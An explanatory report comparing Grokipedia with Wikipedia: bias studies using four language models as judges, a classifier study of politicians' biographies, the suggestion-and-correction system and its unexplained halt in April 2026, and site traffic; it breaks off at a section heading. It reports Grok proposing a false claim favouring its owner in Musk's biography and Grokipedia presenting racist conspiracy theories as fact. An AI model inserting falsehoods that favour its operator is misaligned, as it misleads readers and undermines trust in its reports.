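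AllSides, a company that rates the political bias of news outlets, makes a similar complaint about Wikipedia's ratings of sources. Wikipedia's editors had rated 22 of the 29 right-leaning outlets AllSides checked as generally unreliable or worse, and 84% of the left-leaning outlets as generally reliable. These numbers would be strong evidence of political bias if the two groups of outlets were equally accurate, but AllSides's ratings don't measure accuracy.

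Three quite different methods show a lean in the same direction, and none shows a large one. This is fairly good evidence that Wikipedia had a mild left-of-centre slant on American politics, at least up to 2022, but much weaker evidence that activists caused it.

### Four language models as judges

Evidence that Wikipedia is slanted doesn't show that Grokipedia is neutral. In July 2026, Vlahos and colleagues compared the two sites' articles on politicians, using pages they had downloaded on 26 March, when Grokipedia 0.2 was online.

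They began with a list of 9,752 people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Most had to go, usually because they lacked an article on one of the sites. That left 1,394 politicians from 145 countries, including 86 from Britain and 75 from the United States. The researchers gave each politician the scores that political scientists had assigned to their party on nine scales. One covers economics, with "right-wing" meaning a smaller role for government. The others cover:

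- immigration
- equality for LGBT people
- women's place in the labour market
- cultural inclusivity, or rejecting the idea that one group or nation is superior
- keeping religion out of political argument
- avoiding populist rhetoric
- not handing out benefits in return for votes
- political pluralism, or commitment to free elections and democratic norms

Four language models then rated the articles for bias: Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, DeepSeek V4 Pro from China and Mistral Medium 3.5 from France. Each model rated every article once, on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), with 0 for neutral. The prompt included the politician's name and the article's text, but not the name of the encyclopedia it came from.

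Vlahos and colleagues measured the amount of bias, whatever its direction, by averaging the ratings without their minus signs. Otherwise a flattering article and an equally hostile one would cancel out and look like two neutral ones.

| Judge | Rated neutral: Grokipedia | Rated neutral: Wikipedia | Average bias: Grokipedia | Average bias: Wikipedia | Gap in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 0.946 | 0.707 | 0.239 |
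| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 0.284 | 0.192 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% | 0.203 | 0.127 | 0.076 |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 0.424 | 0.383 | 0.041 |

Every judge found more bias in Grokipedia. Averaged over the four, they rated 39% of its articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's.

Those two percentages depend heavily on Claude, which found bias in most of what it read. Without Claude, they fall to about 24% for Grokipedia and 18% for Wikipedia. Claude also has the largest absolute gap between the two sites, partly because it gave the most severe ratings overall. The relative gap is largest for DeepSeek, which found 60% more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, compared with 34% more for Claude and 11% more for Grok. So it isn't safe to say that 39% of Grokipedia's political biographies are slanted, but every judge found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

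Grok's ratings are the most interesting, because a model might be expected to rate its own family's writing favorably. It rated 976 of the Wikipedia articles neutral and 914 of Grokipedia's. This small difference, 62 articles out of 1,394, is probably not due to chance, but a reader who opened a handful of pages on each site could easily miss it.

### Which politicians does each site favour?

Vlahos and colleagues then looked at whether a politician's ideology predicted the difference between the two ratings. They used linear regression, which finds the equation that best fits the data:

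Wikipedia rating − Grokipedia rating = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₉x₉ + ε

Each x is a politician's score on one of the nine scales, measured in standard deviations above or below the group's average. Each β, called a coefficient, is how much the difference in ratings changes when that score rises by one standard deviation and the other eight stay the same. The intercept, α, is the expected difference for a politician who is average on all nine scales. The last term, ε, is the part of the difference that ideology doesn't account for. A positive difference means Wikipedia's article is more favorable to the politician, and a negative one means Grokipedia's is.

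The intercept was −0.165, so Grokipedia's coverage of the average politician was more favourable than Wikipedia's. Economic ideology had the largest coefficient, −0.226. For a politician one standard deviation to the right on economics and average on everything else, the expected difference is −0.165 − 0.226 = −0.391, so Grokipedia is more favourable by about four-tenths of a point on a scale where one point separates "neutral" from "somewhat biased". For a politician equally far to the left, it is −0.165 + 0.226 = 0.061, so Wikipedia is very slightly more favourable.

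The coefficient for support for LGBT equality was 0.172, so politicians from socially liberal parties did relatively better on Wikipedia. Support for women's equality at work had a smaller coefficient in the same direction, 0.055. The coefficient for political pluralism was −0.081, so politicians whose parties respect democratic norms did relatively better on Grokipedia.

Comparing two articles about the same person is a good way to handle the problem that troubled Rozado's study. A minister who went to prison will have a grim biography on both sites, and subtracting one rating from the other removes most of the effect. But subtraction can't show which of the two articles is off-centre. For that the researchers ran a separate regression for each site:

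| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing on economics | −0.005 | 0.221 |
| Supports LGBT equality | 0.077 | −0.095 |
| Open to immigration | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| Supports women's equality at work | 0.005 | −0.050 |
| Committed to political pluralism | 0.038 | 0.119 |
| Avoids populism | −0.025 | −0.066 |

A positive coefficient means a more favourable portrait. On economics, Wikipedia's coefficient is practically zero, and nearly all the difference between the sites comes from Grokipedia portraying free-market politicians more favourably. On LGBT equality, the two lean in opposite directions by similar amounts. Wikipedia's only other statistically significant tilt, and only barely so, is towards politicians open to immigration.

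On social issues, the judges did detect the liberal bias that Musk complains about, but they detected no bias against the economic right. Grokipedia had more tilts than Wikipedia, and its largest was about three times the size of Wikipedia's.

Grokipedia's articles were also more flattering in general. Combining the regression's figures for the four judges gives an average rating of about +0.19 for Grokipedia and +0.03 for Wikipedia. Some of what the judges counted as bias may therefore be the puffery common in language models' writing, which needn't be politically motivated.

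### Can language models judge neutrality?

Researchers who test chatbots usually find them left of centre, and Vlahos and colleagues describe Claude as typical. Left-leaning judges might rate a fair portrait of a conservative as flattering. Some tests put Grok with the left-leaning majority, but another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. Grok agreed with the other judges about which site is more biased, which makes their politics a less likely explanation, but all four could still share a blind spot.

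The judges agreed on the ranking, but all four gave individual articles the same rating only 24% of the time. Their ratings rarely pointed in opposite directions, and most disagreements were about how much praise or criticism makes an article biased. Such disagreements tend to average out over 1,394 pairs, but they would matter a great deal to anyone using one model's rating to call one article biased.

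Musk's supporters might object more to the prompt's definition of neutrality, which Vlahos and colleagues modelled on Wikipedia's. Grokipedia has not published a definition they could have used instead.

To see whether the wording had affected the result, they deleted the definition and had the judges rate 100 of the pairs again. Of the 800 new ratings, 86% were identical to the old ones and 94% had the same direction (for, against or neutral). Some of the changes would probably have happened anyway, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The check is reassuring but not quite conclusive, because about 50 ratings changed direction, and the gap between the sites would be only about 37 ratings in a sample of 800. The changes would have erased the gap only by a strange coincidence, but reporting the gap with and without the definition would have shown whether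 they did.

Deleting the definition also can't remove what the judges learned in training. Training data often includes Wikipedia, so the models may have learned from it what a neutral encyclopedia article looks like. The natural remedy would be to use human judges with a range of political views. Vlahos and colleagues say nobody has yet checked whether these ratings match human ratings.

### Do conservatives get a more conservative biographer?

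*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) measures the political lean of American politicians' biographies with Political DEBATE, a program trained to classify political text, rather than asking a chatbot for its opinion of each article. For each sentence, the program estimates the probability that the writer supports conservatives and the probability that the writer supports liberals. The sentence's lean is the first probability minus the second, and the biography's lean is the average across its sentences.

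The paper's main example is a sentence about Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signing a law against abortion. Wikipedia reports the signing, while Grokipedia's version begins by calling DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate". With that change, the program's estimate of the probability that a supporter of conservatives wrote the sentence rises from almost 0 to almost 1. The example also shows how sensitive the program is. DeWine has opposed abortion for a long time, and saying so isn't necessarily taking his side, although "pro-life" is the term his side uses.

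In February 2026, when version 0.2 was online, 89% of the 572 Republicans had a more conservative-sounding biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The average shift was 0.126. For the 590 Democrats, the average was effectively zero (0.001), with 53% of biographies moving right. Koch and Posztos repeated the comparison on 8 November, after the release of version 0.3, and the averages for the same people were almost unchanged, at 0.125 and 0.000.

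The Democratic average hides some movement. For 1,022 of the politicians in the November sample, Koch and Posztos had a score based on their votes in Congress, running from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. The shift between the two encyclopedias followed a straight line:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A conservative with a score of 0.5 moves about 0.18 to the right, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, so Democrats more moderate than that tend to move right and those more liberal tend to move left. Koch and Posztos call this stretching the spectrum. They suggest that Grok may be writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, and conclude that it doesn't favour a party.

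That conclusion seems a little generous. If Grok stretched the spectrum evenly, a politician with a voting score of zero would not move, but the formula puts that person 0.067 to the right. Grokipedia appears to both exaggerate the differences between politicians and add a smaller shift to the right.

Koch and Posztos also tested whether Grokipedia describes candidates more favourably if Musk has backed them with money. They compared 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it hadn't. The average shift was 0.172 for the first group and 0.156 for the second, a difference well within what chance could produce. The groups are small, so the comparison could have missed a modest bias, but there is no sign of a large one.

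The program can't distinguish agreeing with a politician from describing the politician's views in detail. An article with several extra paragraphs on a senator's campaign against gun control will score as more conservative even if every sentence is fair. Koch and Posztos acknowledge this, but they found a similar stretch in the third of pairs whose articles were closest in length, which suggests that extra material isn't the whole explanation.

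### Topics, introductions and news outlets

The earliest studies covered more than politicians. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sites' articles on abortion, cannabis legalisation, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. The researchers downloaded the articles in November and December 2025, so the Grokipedia ones could be from version 0.1 or 0.2. They used a program trained on newspaper articles to score each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right).

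Most of the articles leaned left on both sites. Grokipedia's average was further right than Wikipedia's on all six subjects, clearly so on four, but it was well right of the scale's midpoint only on cannabis and gun control, at about 0.6. Grokipedia also tended to put right-leaning sentences nearer the top, where people are more likely to read them.

Six pairs of articles is a very small sample, and some of the program's labels are puzzling. In one sentence, Grokipedia gave the death toll of the Sandy Hook school shooting and reported that the killings renewed calls for federal action. The program classed that sentence as left-leaning, and it classed a sentence on the Czech Republic's constitutional right to armed self-defence as right-leaning. Both sentences state facts. The program may be detecting which facts each side likes to mention, which would reflect an article's emphasis but not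 whether that emphasis is fair.

Hadad and colleagues compared version 0.1 with Wikipedia using 395 pairs of articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They took the 374 pairs with long enough introductions and used a small language model to mark each sentence that contained praise or dwelt on conflict. The two encyclopedias were broadly similar, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.65, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. The exceptions were mostly in US politics. Grokipedia's introductions contained more praise and less controversy in the articles on Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and Steve Bannon. They also contained more praise in the articles on Rudy Giuliani, Laura Loomer and Alex Jones.

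Musk's critics would expect his encyclopedia to flatter these people. But the differences were smaller in the rest of the larger group, and Hadad and colleagues describe the shifts as localised.

In *PNAS*, Mohammadi and Yasseri measured the political lean of the news outlets that version 0.1 cited, again using scores based largely on outlets' audiences. Where Grok had kept Wikipedia's text, the two encyclopedias hardly differed. Where the articles diverged, Grokipedia's outlets were further right on average, especially in articles on religion, history, and literature and art, but many individual articles cited outlets further left than Wikipedia's did. In Yasseri and Mohammadi's preprint, which used a scale from −100 (entirely left-leaning) to +100 (entirely right-leaning), the outlets cited most often in the divergent articles averaged about −31 on Wikipedia and −25 on Grokipedia.

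A six-point move on a 200-point scale is small and leaves Grokipedia well to the left of centre. The outlets' scores are also weak evidence of how Grok used their reporting, since an article can cite *The New York Times* ten times and use it only for facts that embarrass Democrats.

Someone who thinks Wikipedia is too far left could fairly read the results on topics and news outlets as progress. Grokipedia's outlets average −25 and Wikipedia's average −31, so Grokipedia does better if the goal is zero. Grokipedia was also closer to the midpoint on most of Eibl and colleagues' subjects. These results are probably the best case for Grokipedia's neutrality in the published research.

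Its weakness is the assumption that the midpoint is neutral. An article on climate change should reflect what climate scientists have found, regardless of where a program trained on newspapers would place it politically. An average near the middle can also come from very different kinds of writing. On abortion, climate change, gun control and immigration, Eibl and colleagues found that Grokipedia's sentences tended to form two clusters, one on the left and one on the right. People would have to read the articles to tell whether this reflects a fair account of each side's arguments, which Wikipedia's own rule calls for on contentious subjects, or a collection of slanted sentences that happen to balance.

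### What readers noticed

Triedman and Mantzarlis read a few articles in version 0.1. The introduction to the entry on Pramila Jayapal, a left-wing Democrat in Congress, said that she had "faced notable controversies", including a backlash for calling Israel a "racist state". The article on Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, said that his time as chief prosecutor had drawn criticism for low prosecution rates in child sexual exploitation cases. Musk has made the same accusation. Both controversies are real and a biography could reasonably include them, but how much prominence they deserve is open to question. Triedman and Mantzarlis's impression was that Grok's changes tended to make such controversies more prominent.

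The introductions for Trump and Rubio are gentler, which suggests a double standard. But two politicians are too few to establish one, and Triedman and Mantzarlis present their impression as anecdotal.

Journalists found more extreme cases in late 2025. Matteo Wong reported in *The Atlantic* that Grokipedia treated "white genocide", a conspiracy theory that someone is deliberately wiping out white people, as fact. *The Guardian* found an article that defended eugenics with supposed "empirical evidence" and attributed criticism of it to suppression by the left.

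These articles failed on accuracy as well as neutrality. Neutrality doesn't require giving a false theory half the space. Johnson and colleagues explain that under Wikipedia's rule, an article about the Earth shouldn't give prominence to the belief that it is flat, although that belief can have its own article. A few pages like the one on "white genocide" could do more harm than thousands of slightly flattering biographies, but they would barely change the averages in the larger studies.

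These examples are good evidence that version 0.1 or an early version 0.2 could present racist claims as respectable. They can't show how common such articles were, because journalists chose them. They also may not reflect what the same pages contain a year later, since Grok may have rewritten them.

### The argument for a counterweight

Several right-wing figures welcomed Grokipedia as a corrective to what they see as liberal dominance of online reference works. On this view, Grokipedia doesn't need to be neutral. If Wikipedia leans left and nearly everyone uses it, a rival that leans right gives people a second opinion.

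This argument has some merit. Wikipedia's editors have little reason to reconsider a slant they all share, and a competitor can at least draw attention to facts they left out. But defending Grokipedia this way means giving up Musk's claim to neutrality, since he promised an encyclopedia without propaganda, not one with the opposite kind.

It also assumes that the two biases roughly cancel, which can be checked for version 0.2 using Vlahos and colleagues' figures. Suppose someone reads both articles on every politician and gives them equal weight. On LGBT equality, the coefficients are 0.077 for Wikipedia and −0.095 for Grokipedia. They average −0.009, so reading both sites removes nearly all the slant. On economics, Wikipedia had no measurable slant, and adding Grokipedia introduces one. The coefficients are −0.005 and 0.221, which average 0.108.

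Koch and Posztos found that both encyclopedias sound more conservative when they describe more conservative politicians, but Grokipedia's language shifts about twice as much as Wikipedia's for the same difference between politicians. Reading both would therefore give someone a more polarised picture of Congress than reading Wikipedia alone, which makes Grokipedia look less promising as a counterweight to Wikipedia.

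Instead of averaging the two encyclopedias, a careful reader could check the footnotes wherever they disagree. A second encyclopedia with different editorial practices could be quite valuable to that reader, even if it is biased. It would be much less useful to someone who reads only the site that matches their politics.

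## How are mistakes corrected, and what happened when corrections stopped?

Musk promised that readers who found a mistake in Grokipedia could ask Grok to fix it, and that Grok would either do so or explain why not. He only partly kept that promise in version 0.1, where readers could ask for corrections but couldn't see what Grok had decided. Version 0.2 came much closer to what he had promised for about five months, but in late April 2026 Grok stopped ruling on suggestions altogether.

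### One correction on Wikipedia

A reader who notices that a Wikipedia article gives the wrong opening year for a bridge can click "edit", change the year, cite a source and publish the new version with a short note explaining why. The new version appears at once, and anyone can use the article's history to compare the old and new text and see who made the change and when. Most edits need no approval, Hart (2025) explains in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, but an active group of volunteers watches the site's list of recent changes.

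If a volunteer thinks the original year was right, they can restore it just as quickly and say why. The reader who changed it can then argue for the change on the article's talk page, where other editors may join in. When people keep undoing each other's work, an administrator can lock the page so that only certain accounts can change it, or block the offenders. Administrators record their reasons for locking a page in a public log.

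These arguments can get very detailed. 404 Media's *Grokipedia is the antithesis of everything that makes Wikipedia good* quotes editors debating which deaths belong in a list of unusual ones. One objected that hippos are so aggressive that being killed by one is not unusual. Another thought deaths by flying beach umbrella were not unusual either.

Under this system, a vandal can publish a wrong year as easily as the reader can correct one, and the error may stay for a long time on a page that nobody watches. The books that ChatGPT invented got into Wikipedia's references this way.

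### What readers could do in version 0.1

Readers could suggest changes to version 0.1, but they couldn't edit the text themselves and still can't. Tuquero reported on 12 November 2025, while 0.1 was still online, that registered users could suggest edits. DiResta used the suggestion box that month to report the false claim that her team had censored 22 million tweets, and Grok corrected her entry about two weeks later. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which archived Grokipedia's edits, also has a record of ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales from the week of the launch. Hart wrote in December that 0.1's articles had been "locked" until version 0.2 came out, which is accurate only for direct editing.

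Users could not track a suggestion after sending it. Tuquero could not find out whether a person or Grok handled reported errors, how they reached a decision, or how long it took. DiResta wrote that on Wikipedia she could post counter-evidence on a talk page, argue with human editors and appeal, whereas on Grokipedia she was writing to a bot that might not process her messages.

Two weeks is a long time for a false accusation to stay in someone's biography. Wikipedia can be slow too, particularly for people who want changes to articles about themselves, but any other reader who spotted the error there could have removed it within a minute. Grokipedia 0.1, which Musk called better than Wikipedia, was clearly worse at correcting mistakes.

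### What version 0.2 added

In version 0.2, a reader who wants to correct the bridge's opening year highlights it, clicks "Suggest Edit" and fills in a form with a summary of the change and, optionally, replacement text and supporting sources. The suggestion enters a queue with the status "in review". Grok then approves or rejects it and writes out its reasons. If Grok approves the change, it also makes the edit, and the status becomes "implemented".

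The public could now see some of this process. Each article had a log of suggestions and decisions, and the site had a running feed of edits. Hart was not impressed with either. When he looked, Grokipedia's count of approved edits was 22,319, but he had no way to list them or find out who had suggested them. An article's log opened in a tiny pop-up that he had to scroll through by hand and couldn't sort, and it didn't show where in the article Grok had made a change. Wikipedia's logs can be sorted by page or by user.

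Hart also found Grok inconsistent. In Musk's biography, a reader asked Grok to verify a quotation linking the fall of Rome to low birth rates. Grok rejected the request as unnecessary, but accepted a similar request with different wording and added the kind of information it had just called unnecessary. The same article used a mixture of names and pronouns for Musk's transgender daughter, because Grok had processed readers' conflicting suggestions one at a time.

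Wikipedia's volunteers also contradict each other, but they can point to an earlier discussion and ask others to stick to it. Grokipedia had no published guidelines for suggestions. Someone whose suggestion was rejected could rephrase it and try again, which encourages people who want to slant an article.

Grok has the advantage of reviewing a change before publishing it. Hart found that it had rejected repeated suggestions that far fewer people died in the Holocaust than really did. On Wikipedia, a false edit like this to an unprotected page would stay up until a volunteer removed it, so administrators had locked the corresponding pages. Hart saw no sign that Grokipedia could lock a page or block a persistent offender, so its articles depended on Grok making the right decision every time.

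### Grok's suggestions to itself

In *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (CJR, February 2026), the Tow Center analyzed the Grokipedia edits it had collected. Suggestions from Grok had surged in December and come to make up more than three-quarters of the total. Many seemed to draw on trending topics or the day's news on X. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. If Grok made three-quarters of the suggestions and those rates applied throughout, about three-quarters of the accepted changes were also its own.

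The similar acceptance rates show no sign that Grok favoured its own work. But the people sending suggestions included spammers, vandals and political campaigners, so a capable AI editor's proposals should have been accepted noticeably more often. Either Grok's proposals were not much better than other people's or Grok was too lenient with theirs, and the rates alone can't show which. Nobody appears to have checked a sample of accepted edits to see how many were true.

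Some of Grok's rejections looked sensible. When Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, refused an interview with a Fox News host, Grok proposed adding this to her biography and then rejected the idea, as a human editor might well have done, on the grounds that it would put "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance".

On 31 January 2026, a day after the release of a new batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok also proposed adding to Musk's biography the false claim that the files had never mentioned him. The new batch mentioned him several times. CJR does not say whether Grok accepted the suggestion, so this is evidence that Grok could propose a falsehood in its owner's favour, but not that Grokipedia published it.

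If Grok has learned something false or its instructions are slanted, its self-review could miss the problem, as its fact-checks could. According to CJR, it is unclear how far Musk can influence Grok's decisions. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, called Grokipedia "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project".

### The queue stops

While the system worked, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, according to the Tow Center's data. DiResta later noticed that some suggestions had been in review for more than six weeks.

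She wondered at first whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so she suggested a routine edit saying that SpaceX had sold shares to the public. Other readers had been suggesting the same edit since the day after the sale, and none had received a decision.

To find out whether corrections had stopped across the whole site, DiResta and Robertson looked for the pages where edits were most likely. Grokipedia does not publish a ranking of its pages, but its search box suggests the most-viewed titles containing whatever word someone types. They entered each of the 10,000 most common words in Grokipedia's titles and combined the results into a list of more than 300,000 pages. They found 225,496 suggested edits across 34,519 of those pages.

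The number of decisions on suggestions fell to practically zero after 25 April, and the researchers found none from the three months before they published. On the ChatGPT article, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day they arrived, but every later one was still waiting. Decisions had also stalled on the largest political articles and on the page of a second-division football club, so the subject matter was evidently not the reason.

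Grok could still have been revising articles without recording it. To check, DiResta and Robertson compared copies of about 480 Grokipedia pages that the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had saved before and after 24 April. The body text had not changed on any of them. If Grok had altered even 1% of pages between the copies, the chance of finding no change in a random sample of 480 would be 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or about 0.8%.

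The sample was not random, since the Wayback Machine tends to save popular pages more often. This probably makes the result stronger, because popular pages would normally be edited the most. The result would be weaker if many of the later copies were saved soon after 24 April, a possibility the researchers don't discuss. Even so, the result and the frozen queue together are good evidence that Grokipedia had stopped changing.

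A surge of junk suggestions does not seem to have caused the halt. The site had tagged 97% of the suggestions as updates to information, and Grok had accepted 76.5% of these before the halt. The tag doesn't prove that a suggestion was true, or even sincere, but Grok had been handling such suggestions without difficulty. Grok's own proposals, 57.8% of the total in this sample, had stopped in stages between March and mid-April, before readers noticed anything wrong. DiResta and Robertson take this as a sign that the shutdown began inside xAI's systems.

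The backlog had reached 13,002 suggestions by August. They can't all have arrived after the halt, because people were sending about 216 a week to the pages in the sample, or a little over 3,000 between late April and early August. Most of the backlog therefore seems to be older, which suggests that Grok had been leaving some suggestions undecided even when the system was working. A median of three minutes is compatible with this, because a median doesn't show how long the slowest suggestions took.

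The halt wasted the work of a small group of enthusiasts. Thirteen people had suggested nearly 40,000 edits, 42.6% of all those suggested by humans, and the most active had sent more than 8,000 corrections to 4,000 pages. One frequent contributor wrote on X that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged his complaint but couldn't give him an update.

xAI made no announcement. It did not reply to The Verge's questions, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. DiResta had not asked the company for comment. In a podcast, *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), she explained that her last three emails had got poop emojis in reply. The nearest thing to a confirmation came from Grok, which told users on X that edits had stopped in April while the model was being reworked. DiResta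 suspected that it was just repeating her article.

### How accepted edits became rejected ones

DiResta and Robertson also compared the Tow Center's archive with the live Grokipedia site and found that many edits once listed as accepted now appeared as rejected.

The cause seems to have been a mass rewrite of the articles on 14 March. Grokipedia attaches each suggested change to the exact text the reader highlighted, so the link breaks if a rewrite replaces that text. The site then marked these suggestions as "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found". In several cases the article still appeared to contain what the reader had proposed. For example, nine of the ten early edits to the Prunella Scales article now show as rejected, although Grok seems to have incorporated them.

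This looks like a software fault, and nothing suggests that anyone at xAI meant to falsify the record. But a reader whose correction had succeeded would now see it marked as failed, and a researcher counting decisions on the live site would get the wrong count. The 76.5% acceptance rate may also be too low if it includes relabelled edits.

The fault was discovered only because the Tow Center had kept its own copy. Making another would have been harder, because the public feed the center had used to gather its data stopped working sometime between 12 January and 5 March. Wikipedia, by contrast, keeps every old version of an article in full, and rewriting the article doesn't change them.

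### The restart

Grok resumed reviewing Grokipedia at the end of September 2026, around the release of version 0.3. On 30 September, a Turkish report, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), said Grok was rechecking some articles and again processing readers' suggestions. The same day, Монахова reported in Russian, in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, that Grok had already rechecked the pages on Barack Obama and Musk. A brief Chinese item, DoNews' *Grokipedia v0.3上线* (2026), adds that the new version has a rebuilt page for live edits, but the item is weak evidence because it carries a notice that an AI generated it.

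Camestros Felapton, whose blog post is probably the most useful account of what happened next, found that the new updates had missed many errors on less prominent pages. Adair's experience suggests the same, since Grok had been running again for weeks when he counted the errors in his biography in November.

Nobody appears to have repeated DiResta and Robertson's count since the restart, so it is unclear whether Grok ever accepted or rejected the 13,002 waiting suggestions, how quickly it now decides, or whether the relabelled edits have their old status back. xAI also doesn't seem to have explained the halt.

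### Speed against openness

Three minutes is impressive for a considered reply, but simple corrections are faster on Wikipedia, where edits appear immediately. Grok's speed matters most to people who can't make the change themselves, such as the subject of a biography, who may have to wait for a volunteer to take an interest on Wikipedia. Quick reviews would be an improvement for them, provided that the system kept running and they could appeal to someone else when it was wrong.

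Mohammadi and Yasseri make the main argument for Wikipedia's slower methods in their *PNAS* paper. In a passage that DiResta and Robertson quote, they write that Wikipedia's openness "renders bias visible and contestable through edits, disputes, and deliberation". They argue that an AI encyclopedia puts any bias inside the model's behaviour, where outsiders can't examine it. Their argument holds even if Wikipedia is no less biased, as long as people can find the bias and do something about it.

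Sacks, a critic of Wikipedia, complained that activists fight reasonable corrections. An outsider who disagrees with an established group of editors does face people with more time and a much better knowledge of the rules. The outsider will still lose, even if each reversal is public and politely explained. Larry Sanger thinks the problem lies in the system itself. According to DiResta, he wants Wikipedia to name the arbitrators and other powerful volunteers who now work anonymously. He also wants it to drop the consensus requirement and allow parallel articles with declared viewpoints, such as a "pro-life" and a "pro-choice" entry on abortion.

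The critics have a point, since a visible bias may persist for years if the people who decide all share it. Greenstein and Zhu found that revisions to existing articles had done little to reduce Wikipedia's slant. But they could see this because Wikipedia publishes every revision. The critics can use the same record to make their case, and some of them could edit articles themselves. Naming the arbitrators would make them more accountable, but it would also expose them to pressure when Republican politicians are already demanding volunteers' names.

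Grokipedia adopted neither of Sanger's reforms. It replaced a group of editors who may be biased with a single editor whose instructions are secret. If those instructions favour a view, an outsider can't recruit allies, cite a rule or wait for new editors. Rephrasing a correction request may work, but success depends more on luck and persistence than on being right.

Having one editor also makes it easier for editing to stop across the whole site. In the podcast with Klonick and colleagues, DiResta weighed the fragility of machines against the biases of humans, and thought an AI encyclopedia with more people involved would at least have somebody working when the machine broke down. According to The Next Web, volunteers edit Wikipedia about 250,000 times a day, more than all the suggestions that DiResta and Robertson found on Grokipedia's popular pages. If thousands of those volunteers left,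 the rest could still correct errors such as a wrong opening year for a bridge.

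## Who uses Grokipedia, directly and through chatbots?

Grokipedia has far fewer readers than Wikipedia, and most of its launch visitors stopped coming within two weeks. Chatbots have also passed its content on to people who never opened the site, but they cite it far less often than Wikipedia, and several reduced their citations of it in early 2026.

### Visits to the site

Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, estimates that Grokipedia's visits from the United States peaked at just over 460,000 on 28 October 2025. They averaged about 35,000 a day between 8 and 11 November, a fall of 92%, while version 0.1 was still online. English Wikipedia had about 7.1 billion page views from human readers in October, or nearly 230 million a day, according to Triedman and Mantzarlis's figures. The Wikipedia figure counts page views worldwide rather than visits from the United States, but that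 difference can't explain such a large gap.

In June 2026, when version 0.2 was online, Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits and ranked 11,022nd among the world's websites, according to the Similarweb estimates that DiResta and Robertson quote. That is about 223,000 visits a day. The November figure covered only the United States, so comparing the two doesn't show how much traffic grew. If a typical visit to Wikipedia covers three pages, and its traffic in June was close to October's, English Wikipedia had roughly 340 times as many visits as Grokipedia.

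June's total appears to be the latest published. Traffic reportedly dropped sharply again between August and September, and there is no good figure for version 0.3.

Similarweb estimates traffic without access to xAI's own records. It tracks the browsing of a panel of people who share their data, adds data from partner companies, and scales the result up to the whole population. This method is less accurate for small sites. If, hypothetically, the panel included one in every thousand American web users, Grokipedia's 35,000 daily visits would be estimated from about 35 recorded visits, and chance alone would typically change that count by about six (the square root of 35), or 17%. An error of that size hardly matters in a comparison with Wikipedia, which gets hundreds of times as many visits.

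Grokipedia's own counters show much bigger numbers. DiResta and Robertson found that the counters had recorded over 83 million views of Barack Obama's article since the launch, and 16 million of Musk's. At June's rate, the whole site would have had only about 62 million visits by early August, fewer than the views recorded for Obama's article alone. The counters probably include bots, which are programs that load pages automatically, often to copy them. UTS notes that some bots imitate human visitors to avoid detection. Wikipedia has trouble with bots too, and UnHerd reports that the Wikimedia Foundation learned of an 8% fall in its human traffic only after a surge in bots.

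### The rise and fall in Google

Google and Bing had each indexed more than 400 Grokipedia pages within a week of the launch, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google & Bing Are Indexing Grokipedia* (2025). Hundreds of thousands more were indexed later. Stan Ventures' *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*, a marketing agency's blog post based on estimates from Ahrefs, puts the site's monthly visits from search at 64,000 in November, 290,000 in December and 922,000 in January. Visits peaked at 1.16 million in February and were below 210,000 by April.

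These numbers are rough. Law, also using Ahrefs data, put traffic at 1.3 million a month in early March and wrote that it had already halved, which implies a peak of about 2.6 million. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) includes data from two other trackers that show the fall starting slightly earlier, with a peak in January and a rapid drop in early February. At that point, a search for "Grokipedia" could show Wikipedia above Grokipedia's own site.

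Google doesn't seem to have explained the drop. It does not object to AI-written text as such. According to its guidelines for the people who rate search results, quoted in Sistrix's *Google vs. AI Content*, AI can produce both high-quality and low-quality pages. Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, thinks Grokipedia followed a pattern he calls "Mt. AI", in which a site publishes huge numbers of AI-written pages and rises rapidly in Google, then falls sharply as Google's systems adjust.

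Gabe's explanation is plausible, but he inferred it from the shape of a graph. Google's public list of ranking updates has only one for February, and it concerned Discover, a feed of recommended articles, not ordinary search. Google also makes changes that it doesn't list. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026), Gabe describes a further drop that coincided with a listed update in late March. He also reported a drop in August, which PPC Land connects with the halt in Grokipedia's updates. The halt can't explain the February drop, because Grok was still editing articles then.

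### How a chatbot comes to cite Grokipedia

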